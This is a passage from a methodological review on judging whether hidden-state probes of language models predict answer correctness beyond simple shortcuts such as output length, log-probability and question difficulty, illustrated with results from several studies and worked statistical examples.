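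Another difficulty was that the model made too few mistakes once the labels were corrected. With a longer limit, the held-out data contained only 21 incorrect answers, below the minimum of 30 Kirin had set beforehand. A larger test on 2,000 problems (bottom row) had 85 incorrect answers. Its estimated gain of 0.059 is close to the original 0.066, but the interval now includes zero. Kirin calls such a result unresolved because the data neither establish a gain nor rule out a sizeable one.

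The logic puzzles show the effect of leaving difficulty out of the baseline. On the first set, the log-probabilities of the first 48 tokens were almost useless, and the probe appeared to add 0.243. But the question's proof depth and prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, and including them in the baseline reduced the gain to 0.073 (interval −0.014 to 0.162).

Kirin thought of this check only after seeing the first result, so it was tested on the second set of 1,164 new questions, with the analysis fixed in advance. Six features were added to the baseline: prompt length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The remaining gain of 0.053 is fragile because it depends on how the questions are divided into folds. Across 31 other ways of dividing them, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

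Including the correct option in the baseline deliberately breaks the rule about availability, since nobody would know it for a new question. Kirin included it because the hidden states already revealed it. On 155 questions that the model went on to answer wrongly, a probe trained to predict the model's choice picked the correct option 70% of the time. Without this feature in the baseline, the probe could have gained from any tendency of the model to do better when, say, the right answer is "True". This baseline is stricter than any that could be used in practice, so a gain over it is more convincing, but a probe that shows no gain may still be useful.

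The fall from 0.153 to 0.053 also reflects two changes, the addition of question features to the baseline and a new way of combining the baseline with the hidden states. In the earlier method, Kirin compressed the hidden states and the baseline features together using principal component analysis. The few baseline features nearly vanished among the 24,576 hidden-state numbers, keeping 0.011% of the weight in one set of questions. The combined model was effectively the probe alone, which is why two rows of the table have the same AUROC for "Hidden states" and "Both". The increases in those rows are differences between the probe and the baseline, not gains from combining them. The later method compresses only the hidden states and then adds the other features. In head-to-head comparisons on the second set, the probe's lead was 0.153 over log-probability and 0.002 once the question features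 were included.

Question difficulty does not fully explain the probe's performance, however. Kirin also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so that every question feature was identical. In 73 held-out pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (interval 63.6% to 83.1%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe succeeded mainly when the wrong answer came sooner. Across all 237 pairs, it was right in 76% of such pairs and 52% of the rest. It may have been detecting that the model was heading for an early answer. The time of the answer would not be a fair baseline feature, because it is not yet known at 48 tokens.

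The same comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K, where the probe was right in 53% of pairs, and on a related model, where it was right in 57%. The evidence for a signal beyond difficulty therefore comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

### The model's own answer margin

When a model chooses between fixed answers, the margin between their log-probabilities can be a much stronger baseline than the answer itself. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, 2026) gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

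This looks like knowledge that the model fails to express, but most of it was present in the output probabilities. The model favoured "YES" less strongly when the conclusion was invalid, and the margin between "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold for a "YES", without changing the model, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The table compares the probe with the margin at three model sizes:

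| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | +0.076 | +0.010 | +0.008 |
| 95% interval | [0.057, 0.096] | [0.001, 0.019] | [0.000, 0.019] |

The third row gives head-to-head differences between the probe and the margin, not gains. The differences shrink with size partly through a ceiling effect, because a probe cannot lead by much when the margin's AUROC is already 0.98. As a fraction of the distance between the margin's AUROC and 1, the probe's lead falls less steeply, from about two-thirds at the smallest size to two-fifths at the largest.

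Villuri and colleagues found a larger lead for the probe when Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether a short series of moves on a grid ended at a given position. The margin had an AUROC of only 0.587, which left more room for improvement, and the probe reached 0.704. A strong margin baseline can therefore account for most of a probe's apparent success on one task but leave the probe with a substantial lead on another.

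### Should the baseline include a text classifier?

A classifier trained on the full wording can find patterns that counts and averages miss. Li and colleagues added the whole response to their multiple-choice baseline, which had included only the text of the chosen option. Llama-3.1-8B usually wrote an explanation, and the gain from its hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually wrote a single letter, so its gain barely changed.

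A few well-chosen text features may be enough for a strong baseline. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible answer, including its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness better than the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model (AUROC 0.947 versus 0.818 under a strict definition of correctness). The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which simple features can detect. Adding the hidden states to the text features did not improve prediction.

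Taken far enough, a text baseline must leave any probe with nothing to add. Write T for the prompt and all the tokens written so far. The model computes its hidden states from T, so the probe score S is fixed once T is known, and

P(Y | T, S) = P(Y | T)

If Z contains the whole text, the null hypothesis is true for every probe, however accurate, before anyone collects data. But the same argument applies to log-probability, which the model also computes from the text, and nobody concludes that log-probability is useless. To extract everything that T contains, a classifier would need to reproduce the relevant part of the model's computation. Real classifiers have limited size and training data, so in practice the test is whether a probe adds information beyond a particular text classifier.

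Kirin's results depended heavily on the choice of text classifier. On the first set of logic puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758. A simple classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts words and short strings and gives less weight to common ones, reached 0.641 on the same text. DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.770, while a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 0.552. With Qwen alone, the text would have seemed to hold little information.

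DeBERTa's result was unstable. When Kirin labelled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC dropped to 0.523, while the probe reached 0.777. On the second set, which used first conclusions throughout, DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe (0.701 against 0.683). For pairs of answers to the same question, even the TF-IDF classifier roughly matched the probe. So at least on that set, much of what the probe detected was also available in the text.

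A reasonable text baseline does not always match a probe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared probes on safety classifiers with a baseline that used short word sequences from the same input. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the text baseline caught 7% to 56% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed, and the probes caught 29% to 81%, with a gap of at least 21.6 percentage points in every case. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes identified the capabilities that a request required with 79% accuracy on requests with misleading wording, compared with about 62% for text baselines. Neither result concerns the correctness of a language model's answers.

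Whether the baseline should include a text classifier depends on the claim. If the claim is that hidden states contain usable information that is hard to get from the text, the baseline needs the strongest text classifier the researcher can reasonably train. A practical system also needs that comparison if its builders could use a text classifier instead of a probe. If the claim is only that a probe adds to length and log-probability, the main baseline can omit the full text, and the researcher can report the text classifier as a separate, stricter comparison. The researcher should choose the baseline before seeing the test results, because adding or removing features afterward can make the probe's gain disappear or return.

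## Comparing answers of equal length and confidence

If a probe's success comes only from length, that success should disappear among answers of the same length. Researchers can check this without fitting a combined model, either by grouping answers with similar values of a shortcut, such as length or log-probability, or by subtracting the shortcut's estimated effect. Either method can leave some of the shortcut's effect in place or remove some of the real signal along with it.

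### AUROC within length bins

Suppose 80 of 100 short answers are correct, but only 40 of 100 long ones. A probe that scores every short answer 0.8 and every long answer 0.4 adds no information beyond length. Its AUROC is still 0.71, because it ranks short correct answers above long incorrect ones. Within each length group, all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

With real answers, the check works as follows:

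1. Sort the held-out answers by length and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. Calculate the AUROC separately in each bin.
3. Average the results, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

The average is roughly the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one of similar length.

*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used four bins to check an uncertainty score for systems in which several copies of a language model discuss a question over several rounds. Unlike a hidden-state probe, the score combines the summed log-probabilities of all the responses in the discussion. Those sums depend on length, so the score might have measured little else. The table gives averages over 20 combinations of model, discussion method and dataset, with 200 questions in each. CoCoA is an existing measure that combines confidence with agreement among sampled answers.

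| Score | All answers | Within length bins |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.663 | 0.560 |
| UMAS | 0.745 | 0.693 |
| CoCoA | 0.625 | 0.587 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.617 | 0.611 |

UMAS lost about half as much as length did, and its lead over the best existing measure narrowed from 0.120 to 0.082. But that comparison leaves out length, which predicted errors better than any of the four existing measures in this test. With length included, UMAS's lead was 0.082 both before and after the control.

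Length still had an AUROC of 0.560 within the bins, because answers in the same bin were not exactly the same length. A probe that measured only length would have scored 0.560 too, so the baseline for a within-bin result should be length's within-bin AUROC, not 0.5.

Narrower bins remove more of the length effect. *U-Space* used ten bins for each of four datasets, and the AUROC of length fell from 0.686 to 0.524. The paper's own score multiplies the mean entropy of the reasoning by a measure of how closely one hidden state aligns with words that express doubt. That score fell only slightly, from 0.711 to 0.693. TokUR, an existing measure that adds up uncertainty over tokens, fell from 0.696 to 0.602. It had scored higher than mean entropy before the control but scored well below it afterwards.

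When the researchers applied the same control to linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset, the average AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.771 for Gemma 4 and from 0.792 to 0.756 for Qwen3.5, so most of the probes' accuracy did not depend on length. They also trained a Gemma 4 probe on trivia questions and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC was 0.711 overall but 0.461 within length bins, so all of its success on MMLU-Pro came from comparing answers of different lengths.

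Using narrow bins requires many answers in total. Gemma 4 answered 89% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so each bin of 100 answers held about 11 incorrect ones on average. Bins of short answers probably held fewer, since incorrect traces tend to be longer. An AUROC based on two or three incorrect answers is very noisy, and AUROC is undefined for a bin with none. Weighting each bin by its number of correct–incorrect pairs, instead of its number of answers, gives the noisiest bins less influence.

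### Binning by the baseline's prediction

Holding confidence fixed as well as length multiplies the number of bins. Ten length bins crossed with ten confidence bins make 100 cells, so 1,000 answers would average only ten per cell. One alternative is to bin the answers by a single number, the composite baseline's predicted probability that each answer is correct.

This works because of what the null hypothesis implies. Write p(Z) for the true probability that an answer with shortcuts Z is correct. If the probe adds nothing, the probability is still p(Z) once the probe score S is known. Averaging over all the answers that share a value of p(Z) does not change that value, so

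P(Y = 1 | S, p(Z)) = p(Z)

If the probe adds no information beyond length and log-probability, answers with high and low probe scores should be correct equally often when the baseline gives them the same probability of being correct. Answers grouped this way may have very different lengths.

The argument holds only if the baseline's predictions are accurate. If error rates fall and then rise with length but the baseline fits a straight line, its bins will mix answers with different true chances of error, and a probe can appear to add information when it is only detecting length. The predictions must also be out-of-fold, because a baseline scored on its own training answers will partly have memorised their labels.

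### Pairs of equal length

Answers in the same bin can still differ in length. To remove this variation, the researcher pairs each correct answer with every incorrect answer that has the same number of tokens, and counts how often the probe scores the correct one higher. Length cannot distinguish the two answers in any of these pairs. The method is equivalent to using a separate bin for each length and weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

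Li, Wu and Cui (2026) used exact pairs in a study of sentences, *Verifiable but Not Predictable*. They trained linear probes on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a sentence) to predict how many separate units of meaning human annotators had found in each sentence. Longer sentences usually contain more units, and the number of tokens correlated at 0.810 with the annotators' count, a higher correlation than two of the three probes achieved.

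The test data contained 2,341 pairs of sentences with equal numbers of tokens but different numbers of units. The three probes put 67% to 71% of these pairs in the right order. A rule-based program for counting ideas ordered only 42% of them correctly, which is worse than guessing, so its correlation of 0.659 with the annotators' count across all sentences came from length.

The pairs came from only 539 sentences, so many sentences appeared in several pairs. They therefore hold less information than 2,341 independent comparisons would.

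Exact pairs are harder to find among long reasoning traces, because two traces rarely have the same number of tokens. A researcher can instead pair answers whose lengths differ by, say, less than 5% and whose mean log-probabilities are close. This excludes unpaired answers, and the longest incorrect answers are the most likely to be unpaired because few correct answers are that long. The result then applies only to lengths at which both correct and incorrect answers occur, and the researcher should report how many answers were paired.

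Kirin's comparison of answers to the same question is also a form of matching, although the two answers can still differ in length and confidence.

### Adding filler to the reasoning

Bins and pairs cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of whatever makes some answers longer. *U-Space* tested the effect of length directly, using Gemma 4 and 24 short factual questions such as "What color is snow?" The researchers first recorded the model's answer with an empty reasoning section, then filled that section with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3..."). They kept the answer the same and checked at every length that the model would still have chosen it, so any change in a score came from the filler.

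Scores summed over tokens rose because each extra token added to the total. Mean log-probability and mean entropy instead shifted towards greater confidence, because counting is very predictable for the model and a long stretch of it dominates the average. As with averaged hidden states, dividing by the number of tokens does not make these scores independent of length. The hidden-state part of the *U-Space* score, which comes from a single token at the end of the reasoning, changed modestly before levelling off.

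This may explain why two AUROCs unexpectedly rose on Magistral Small, the third model, when the researchers used bins to control for length. The AUROC of the *U-Space* score rose from 0.657 to 0.683 and that of mean entropy from 0.608 to 0.626, while that of the hidden-state part fell slightly, from 0.685 to 0.676. If long incorrect traces contain many predictable tokens, their low average entropy makes them look more reliable than they are. Comparing traces of similar length removes this distortion.

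The experiment did not include trained probes. A researcher could apply an existing probe to padded reasoning, but thousands of tokens of counting are unlike anything in the probe's training data. A change in the probe's score might be due to the unusual content rather than the length.

### Partial correlation

Partial correlation holds a shortcut fixed without dividing the answers into groups. It removes from both the score and the label whatever a straight-line relationship with the shortcut can predict, and then correlates what remains. With one shortcut z, probe score s and label y,

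r(s, y | z) = (r_sy − r_sz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_sz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three quantities. Suppose the probe score correlates at 0.40 with correctness and 0.50 with confidence, and confidence correlates at 0.60 with correctness. The top of the fraction is 0.40 − (0.50 × 0.60) = 0.10 and the bottom is 0.69, so the partial correlation is 0.14. With several shortcuts, one regresses the score and the label separately on all of them, then correlates the two sets of residuals (actual minus predicted values).

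Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this to single tokens instead of whole answers. The label was the model's loss on a token, the negative log-probability it gave to the word that actually came next in a text. The probes were linear, and the correlations used ranks, so a few extreme losses could not dominate. The table shows what happened on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, as Carmichael added controls one at a time:

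| Controls | Correlation of probe score with loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.514 |
| Probability of the most likely token | 0.289 |
| The same, plus the overall size of the hidden state | 0.289 |
| The same, plus entropy | 0.211 |

The standard version of the test stops at the third row. Across 14 models, its two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the original correlation, ranging from 43.8% for GPT-2 to 75.8%.

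The last row shows how much the result depends on the choice of controls. The probability of the most likely token doesn't measure how the remaining probability is spread, which the probe had partly been detecting. A curved relationship with the two standard controls does not seem to explain the rest. When Carmichael replaced the linear control with a small neural network that predicted loss from the same two quantities, the correlation was 0.319, slightly higher than before.

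These percentages should not be applied to probes for answer correctness, because a token's loss is itself a log-probability, which confidence is bound to predict well. The 60.3% figure also doesn't measure how much of the probe's signal is confidence, because the method subtracts the overlap from whichever signal the researcher is testing. In the earlier example, controlling for confidence lowered the probe's correlation from 0.40 to 0.14, but controlling for the probe would also lower confidence's correlation from 0.60 to 0.50.

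Carmichael also used a stricter control. A second neural network learned to predict the loss from the model's final-layer hidden states, and Carmichael held its prediction fixed along with the other variables. Any correlation that remains comes from information in the middle layer that this network did not recover from the final one. Across 26 models, the remaining correlation rose and fell with the standard one, approaching zero where the standard one was weakest.

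A weak network would make this control too easy to pass, so Carmichael varied the network's size from 64 to 512 units. The control is also a stricter test than checking whether a probe adds information beyond length and log-probability. Final-layer hidden states are not a simple shortcut, and a probe that adds nothing to them could still add a great deal to the token probabilities.

### Subtracting length from the hidden states, the score or the label

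Residualization uses the same subtraction but keeps the residuals as data for training or scoring a probe. What it measures depends on where the subtraction takes place.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* applied it to the hidden states. The study used 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and tried to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model's first program would pass its tests. For each of the 2,560 numbers in a hidden state, a regression predicted that number from the prompt's length L, and the probe received only the residual:

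h′ = h − (a + bL)

The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842 after a linear correction for prompt length. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, and three more flexible models of prompt length did no better, so any effect of length that the linear correction missed could not explain the remaining 0.842.

However, the study corrected only for prompt length. LiveCodeBench grades its tasks as easy, medium or hard, and the model solved 40.1% of them on the first attempt. A probe that detected only task difficulty could keep most of its AUROC after this correction. On Kirin's logic puzzles, adding question features to the baseline removed most of the probe's apparent lead.

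A researcher can also correct the finished probe score by subtracting its linear relationship with length. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of hidden-state values before it is converted to the range from 0 to 1. Correcting the score at that stage gives the same result as applying the same weights to corrected hidden states. However, a probe trained on uncorrected states may rely on length and neglect other useful information, so little remains in its score once length is removed. A probe trained on corrected states has to use whatever other information is there. Correcting the score therefore tests an existing probe, while correcting the hidden states before training tests what a new probe could find.

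Carmichael used a regression to predict each token's loss from two shortcuts, the top token's probability and the size of the hidden state, then trained the probe to predict whether the actual loss was above or below that prediction. This directs training towards differences in loss that confidence doesn't explain. But the label records only the direction of the difference, so a loss slightly above the prediction counts the same as one far above it. The probe's score can also still vary with confidence, which is why the evaluation used partial correlation as well.

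For answer correctness, the composite baseline's predicted probability can replace the regression. If the predicted probability that an answer is correct is 0.7, the residual is 0.3 for a correct answer and −0.7 for an incorrect one.

### What a straight line leaves behind

All of these corrections usually assume that each quantity rises or falls with length in a straight line. Suppose one number in the hidden state grows with the square of length, and that both very short and very long answers are often wrong. With ten answers at each length:

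| Length in tokens | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the hidden state | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Straight-line prediction | −1 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Residual | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Wrong answers out of 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Length completely determines the residuals, although their lack of correlation with it makes the correction look successful. The residuals are highest for the shortest and longest answers, and they predict errors with an AUROC of 0.71, while ranking the same answers by raw length gives exactly 0.5. The probe contains only information about length, but a researcher who compared these two scores would conclude that it contains a strong signal unrelated to length.

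This is a realistic risk, since hallucination rates in Wang and Li's chest X-ray data fell and then rose with length. The remedies are the same as for the baseline, such as squared terms or gradient boosting. Length bins are a useful cross-check because they assume no particular curve. In the example, all the answers in a narrow bin would have nearly the same residual, so the AUROC within bins would fall to about 0.5.

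### Fitting the correction on training data

Like the compression of hidden states, the correction has to be fitted on the training folds only, because a correction fitted on test answers adapts to chance patterns in them. The effect is small with one shortcut and hundreds of answers. A flexible correction of the label could do more damage, because if it is flexible enough, it would fit every test label and leave nothing for any probe to predict.

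The LiveCodeBench study refitted its 2,560 regressions for each of 50 random splits, using only the training tasks. Carmichael likewise used the coefficients from the training text to correct the validation and test labels.

Li, Wu and Cui describe how a similar mistake produced believable but false results. In a pilot with 48 sentences, they "whitened" the embeddings, or rescaled them so that their dimensions were uncorrelated and had equal variance. They calculated the rescaling from the same sentences they used for evaluation. With far more dimensions than sentences, this brought the prediction for a left-out sentence close to its own label.

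The pilot suggested that whitening was necessary and that a 2021 embedding model held little information beyond length, with a partial correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.58 for a newer model. Li, Wu and Cui retracted these results and repeated the work with 5,062 training sentences and a separate test set. In the repeated work, the older model reached 0.490 and the best newer one reached 0.455. Whitening had almost no effect on the older model and lowered the newer one to 0.348.

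### When the shortcut carries real information

Removing the variation a probe's score shares with length can also remove what the probe was meant to detect. Suppose hard questions cause both errors and longer answers, and a probe measures difficulty directly. Controlling for length leaves only the part of difficulty that length doesn't predict. The remaining signal may look weak, even though the probe measures the cause of the errors and length is only another effect of difficulty.

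Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, found a pattern that may reflect this in models that answer questions about photographs. They tested whether uncertainty scores could separate questions about poor-quality photographs from questions about clear ones. The label was the quality of the photograph, not the correctness of the answer. The table compares the AUROC of answer length with that of the best score based on repeated sampling, after a control for length:

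| Model | Length alone | Best score after control | Refusals: poor photographs | Refusals: clear photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 71% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.51 | 46% | 2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.65 | 0.82 | 19% | 2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 8% | 1% |

In these four models, length was most informative where refusals were common, and the controlled scores were much lower there. Refusing to describe an unreadable photograph is a sensible response to uncertainty, so whether a model refuses is evidence of how uncertain it is. Refusals probably differ in length from ordinary answers. If so, holding length fixed removes much of that evidence. When the researchers asked for short answers, four models refused less often, and length lost its advantage on Gemma 4's poor photographs.

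The control is still useful, because a score that adds nothing to length is not worth computing when length is already available. But a low AUROC after the control does not mean that the score failed to detect uncertainty. Recording refusal as a separate baseline feature is clearer than using length as a proxy for it. A combined model also keeps both the shortcuts and the probe score in full, so their overlap does not have to be assigned to either one.

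## Adding the probe to the baseline

The researcher measures the gain by comparing the combined model with the composite baseline on new answers. Most of the effort goes into producing a probe score and a baseline that make this comparison fair.

### The comparison step by step

1. Set aside a test set of whole questions, with all their answers.
2. Divide the remaining questions into five folds and use them to give every training answer an out-of-fold probe score.
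3. On the training answers, fit the composite baseline to the shortcuts. Fit the combined model to the same shortcuts plus the out-of-fold probe score, using the same type of model and the same tuning.
4. Retrain the probe on all the training questions and use it to score the test answers.
5. Predict the test answers with both models, calculate the log loss and AUROC of each, and subtract.

When there are few answers, each fifth of the questions can serve as the test set in turn, with steps 2 to 4 repeated each time on the other four-fifths.

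If both models are logistic regressions, the combined model has the form

log-odds of a correct answer = α + β₁z₁ + … + βₖzₖ + γs

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the z's are the shortcuts, and s is the probe's own log-odds, w · h + b. The baseline is the same equation without the γs term. Each model needs its own β's, because the weight on length usually changes once the probe supplies some of the same information. If γ is 0.5, then among answers with identical shortcut values, raising s by 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

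### Why the probe scores must be out-of-fold

If the combined model is fitted on the same answers used to train the probe, it gives the probe's score too much weight, because the probe has partly memorised those answers' labels. *A study of pre-validation* (Höfling and Tibshirani, 2008) shows how large this effect can be, using data from 78 breast cancer patients with measurements on 4,918 genes. One regression turned the gene measurements into a single score that predicted prognosis. A second regression combined that score with six clinical predictors, such as age and tumour size.

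| | Scores from the training patients | Out-of-fold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the gene score | 5.62 | 0.72 |
| Fall in deviance when the score is added | 39.33 | 1.23 |
| p-value for that fall | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.27 |

Deviance is twice the total log loss, so the apparent improvement in log loss shrinks from 0.25 per patient to 0.008. The memorised scores also made the clinical predictors look useless. The p-value for tumour growth into blood vessels was 0.25 in the model with the memorised score and 0.026 in the model with the out-of-fold score.

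Memorised scores exaggerate the gain if the researcher evaluates the combined model on the same answers. On new answers, they can understate it. A weight of 5.62 on a score whose weight should be about 0.72 produces very overconfident predictions, which can make the combined model's log loss worse than the baseline's even when the probe adds information.

Out-of-fold scores do not solve everything. Each answer's label helps to train the probes that score other answers, so the scores and labels remain slightly entangled, and standard significance tests on them can be wrong. Höfling and Tibshirani worked out the simplest case, an ordinary linear regression on p useless inputs that leaves out one patient at a time, with no other predictors. In a large sample, the usual test statistic for the score follows

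(C − p) / √C, where C has a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom

instead of a standard normal distribution. With 100 useless inputs, a one-sided test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 11% of the time.

Höfling and Tibshirani's remedy was a permutation test, which compares the result with results from shuffled data. Shang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-validation Revisited*, point out that this test can fail when the large set of inputs correlates with the small one, as hidden states do with length and log-probability. They derive a corrected distribution for linear and ridge regression and propose a bootstrap for other methods. Researchers may skip the correction altogether, as in the biology papers examined in *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015), which used the uncorrected test. Testing on a separate set of questions avoids the problem,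 because their labels play no part in training the probe.

### One score or the whole hidden state

A researcher can also join the entire hidden state to the shortcuts and train a single model on everything, instead of adding one score. For Qwen3-1.7B, this adds 2,048 inputs to perhaps ten. Shang and colleagues warn against the equivalent in medicine, where thousands of gene measurements can obscure a few useful clinical ones.

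Regularization, the penalty on large weights, is one cause. In a linear regression with n answers and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a penalty of λ on the squared weights shrinks every weight to n / (n + λ) of its unpenalised size. With 600 answers, a λ of 600 halves the weights on 2,048 noisy inputs, which may be appropriate. But it also halves the weight on length, which the baseline could estimate accurately without a penalty. The joined model then uses length less well than the baseline, which can cancel a real contribution from the hidden states. Shared compression can have the same effect, as it did in Kirin's earlier method.

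The probe's single score may miss a weaker signal that the baseline lacks, because a probe trained alone can rely on output length instead.

A compromise is to train the probe with the baseline's log-odds as a fixed part of the equation:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline log-odds + w · h + b

The penalty applies only to w, so it does not shrink the baseline's contribution, and the probe can reduce the loss only by correcting the baseline's predictions. The baseline log-odds must themselves be out-of-fold, or they will leave too little for the probe to learn. The resulting w · h + b can then serve as an ordinary probe score in the five-step comparison.

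### An example from error detection

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used the single-score approach with Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence each time by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A new prompt then repeated each answer, and the model judged whether it was correct and gave a second answer. A linear probe read the hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the instruction to check it.

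The main label was the model's verdict on its own answer, not whether the answer was correct. Mean log-probability alone predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. For the probe, the researchers used out-of-fold scores from five folds:

| Label | Answers included | Baseline AUROC | Probe AUROC | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
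| Model's verdict | All | 0.908 | 0.986 | 1,100.0 |
| Model changed its answer | Incorrect | 0.901 | 0.921 | 237.7 |
| Second answer correct | Incorrect, then changed | 0.475 | 0.614 | 9.5 |

The two AUROC columns compare the probe directly with the baseline. Larger values in the last column are stronger evidence that the probe adds information to the baseline. For the verdict, the baseline also included whether the first answer was correct, which nobody would know in practice, so the comparison was demanding.

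The bottom row is much weaker evidence than the other two. It is based on 856 answers, and the baseline's AUROC is below 0.5, so part of the probe's lead comes from a baseline that did worse than guessing. A statistic of 9.5 corresponds to a p-value of 0.002 under the standard test, but that test can overstate significance with out-of-fold scores. The same bias could not plausibly explain a statistic of 1,100.

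Length was unlikely to matter here because the answers were typically one to three tokens long. A separate classifier using the lengths and wording of the question and answer predicted the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.564. Kumaran and colleagues did not train a probe to predict whether the first answer was correct, so the study does not show that hidden states add information beyond log-probability for that label.

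### Usable information

A probe score is a function of the text, so it couldn't improve on a perfect text classifier. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only the information that a particular family of predictors can use. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but a linear classifier can find the topic only in the original. Similarly, a hidden state can make information already in the text usable.

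For a family of predictors V, such as all logistic regressions, they define the uncertainty that remains about a label Y after seeing an input R as

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can reach from R

With shortcuts Z and probe score S, the usable information that the probe adds is

I_V(S → Y | Z) = H_V(Y | Z) − H_V(Y | Z, S)

The gain in log loss on held-out answers estimates this quantity. Training one predictor on the shortcuts and another on the probe alone, then subtracting their losses, estimates something else:

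H_V(Y | Z) − H_V(Y | S)

In this comparison, the second predictor doesn't use output length or log-probability, so the probe is penalized for lacking information that they provide. Suppose half of all answers are correct. The baseline identifies the label with certainty for 80% of answers and provides no information about the rest, while the probe identifies the label with certainty for exactly the remaining 20% and provides no information about the others.

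| Inputs | Log loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| Baseline | 0.139 |
| Probe | 0.555 |
| Baseline and probe | 0 |

Adding the probe to the baseline lowers the loss from 0.139 to 0, a gain of 0.139, so the probe removes all the uncertainty that the baseline leaves. Subtracting the probe's separate loss from the baseline's gives 0.139 − 0.555 = −0.416, which makes the probe look worthless. Subtracting separate accuracies or AUROCs understates the probe's contribution in the same way.

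This difference changed a finding about ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word embeddings. Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information about parts of speech each layer adds to the word embeddings. Subtracting the embeddings' result from each layer's result gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, which suggests that a fifth of the information is lost between them. Conditioning on the embeddings gave 0.22 and 0.20, reducing the drop from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so the embeddings already supplied about half of the information that seemed to be lost.

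In theory, the usable information cannot be negative, because a logistic regression can always give the probe a weight of zero. Estimates can still be negative, because the definition assumes the best predictor in the family and a model trained on a few hundred answers only approximates it. The approximation is usually worse when the model takes the whole hidden state as input than when it takes one score.

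### The likelihood-ratio test

For two logistic regressions fitted to the same answers, the standard test of whether γ is zero compares how well they fit. Its statistic is

LR = 2n × (baseline log loss − combined log loss)

where both losses come from the n answers used for fitting. If the added inputs are useless and the baseline has the right form, *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains, LR approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each added input. A probe score is one input.

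Take 600 independent answers, scored by a probe that a researcher trained on other questions. The baseline and the combined model are both fitted to these 600 answers, and adding the probe lowers the log loss by 0.012 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. The statistic is

LR = 2 × 600 × 0.012 = 14.4

If the probe were useless, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 14.4 only about 0.015% of the time. The evidence that the probe adds information is strong, but it may add very little. For example, a baseline AUROC of 0.80 would rise only to about 0.81 if half the answers are correct, the shortcuts and the probe score are independent within each class, and each is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes.

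The log losses have to be computed on the fitting data. Even a useless input lowers the log loss there by 1 / (2n) on average, and the chi-square distribution accounts for this. A held-out gain multiplied by 2n does not follow that distribution. The test also cannot be used on the whole hidden state here, because a regression with 2,048 varied inputs can usually fit 600 labels perfectly, even if the inputs are unrelated to the labels.

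The usual test also assumes that the answers are independent. If the 600 answers were really 150 answers repeated four times, the statistic from the distinct ones would be 2 × 150 × 0.012 = 3.6, with a p-value of 0.058. Answers sampled for the same question are not independent, even though they are seldom identical, so the test overstates the evidence.

Small samples can also raise the test's false positive rate. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* reports simulations that added one useless predictor to 15 existing ones. A test meant to give 5% false positives gave 10.3% with 30 cases in one class and 60 in the other, and 5.5% with 480 in each class. Kirin's minimum of 30 incorrect answers would therefore be too low for this test with a baseline of 15 predictors.

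### Why one significance test is enough

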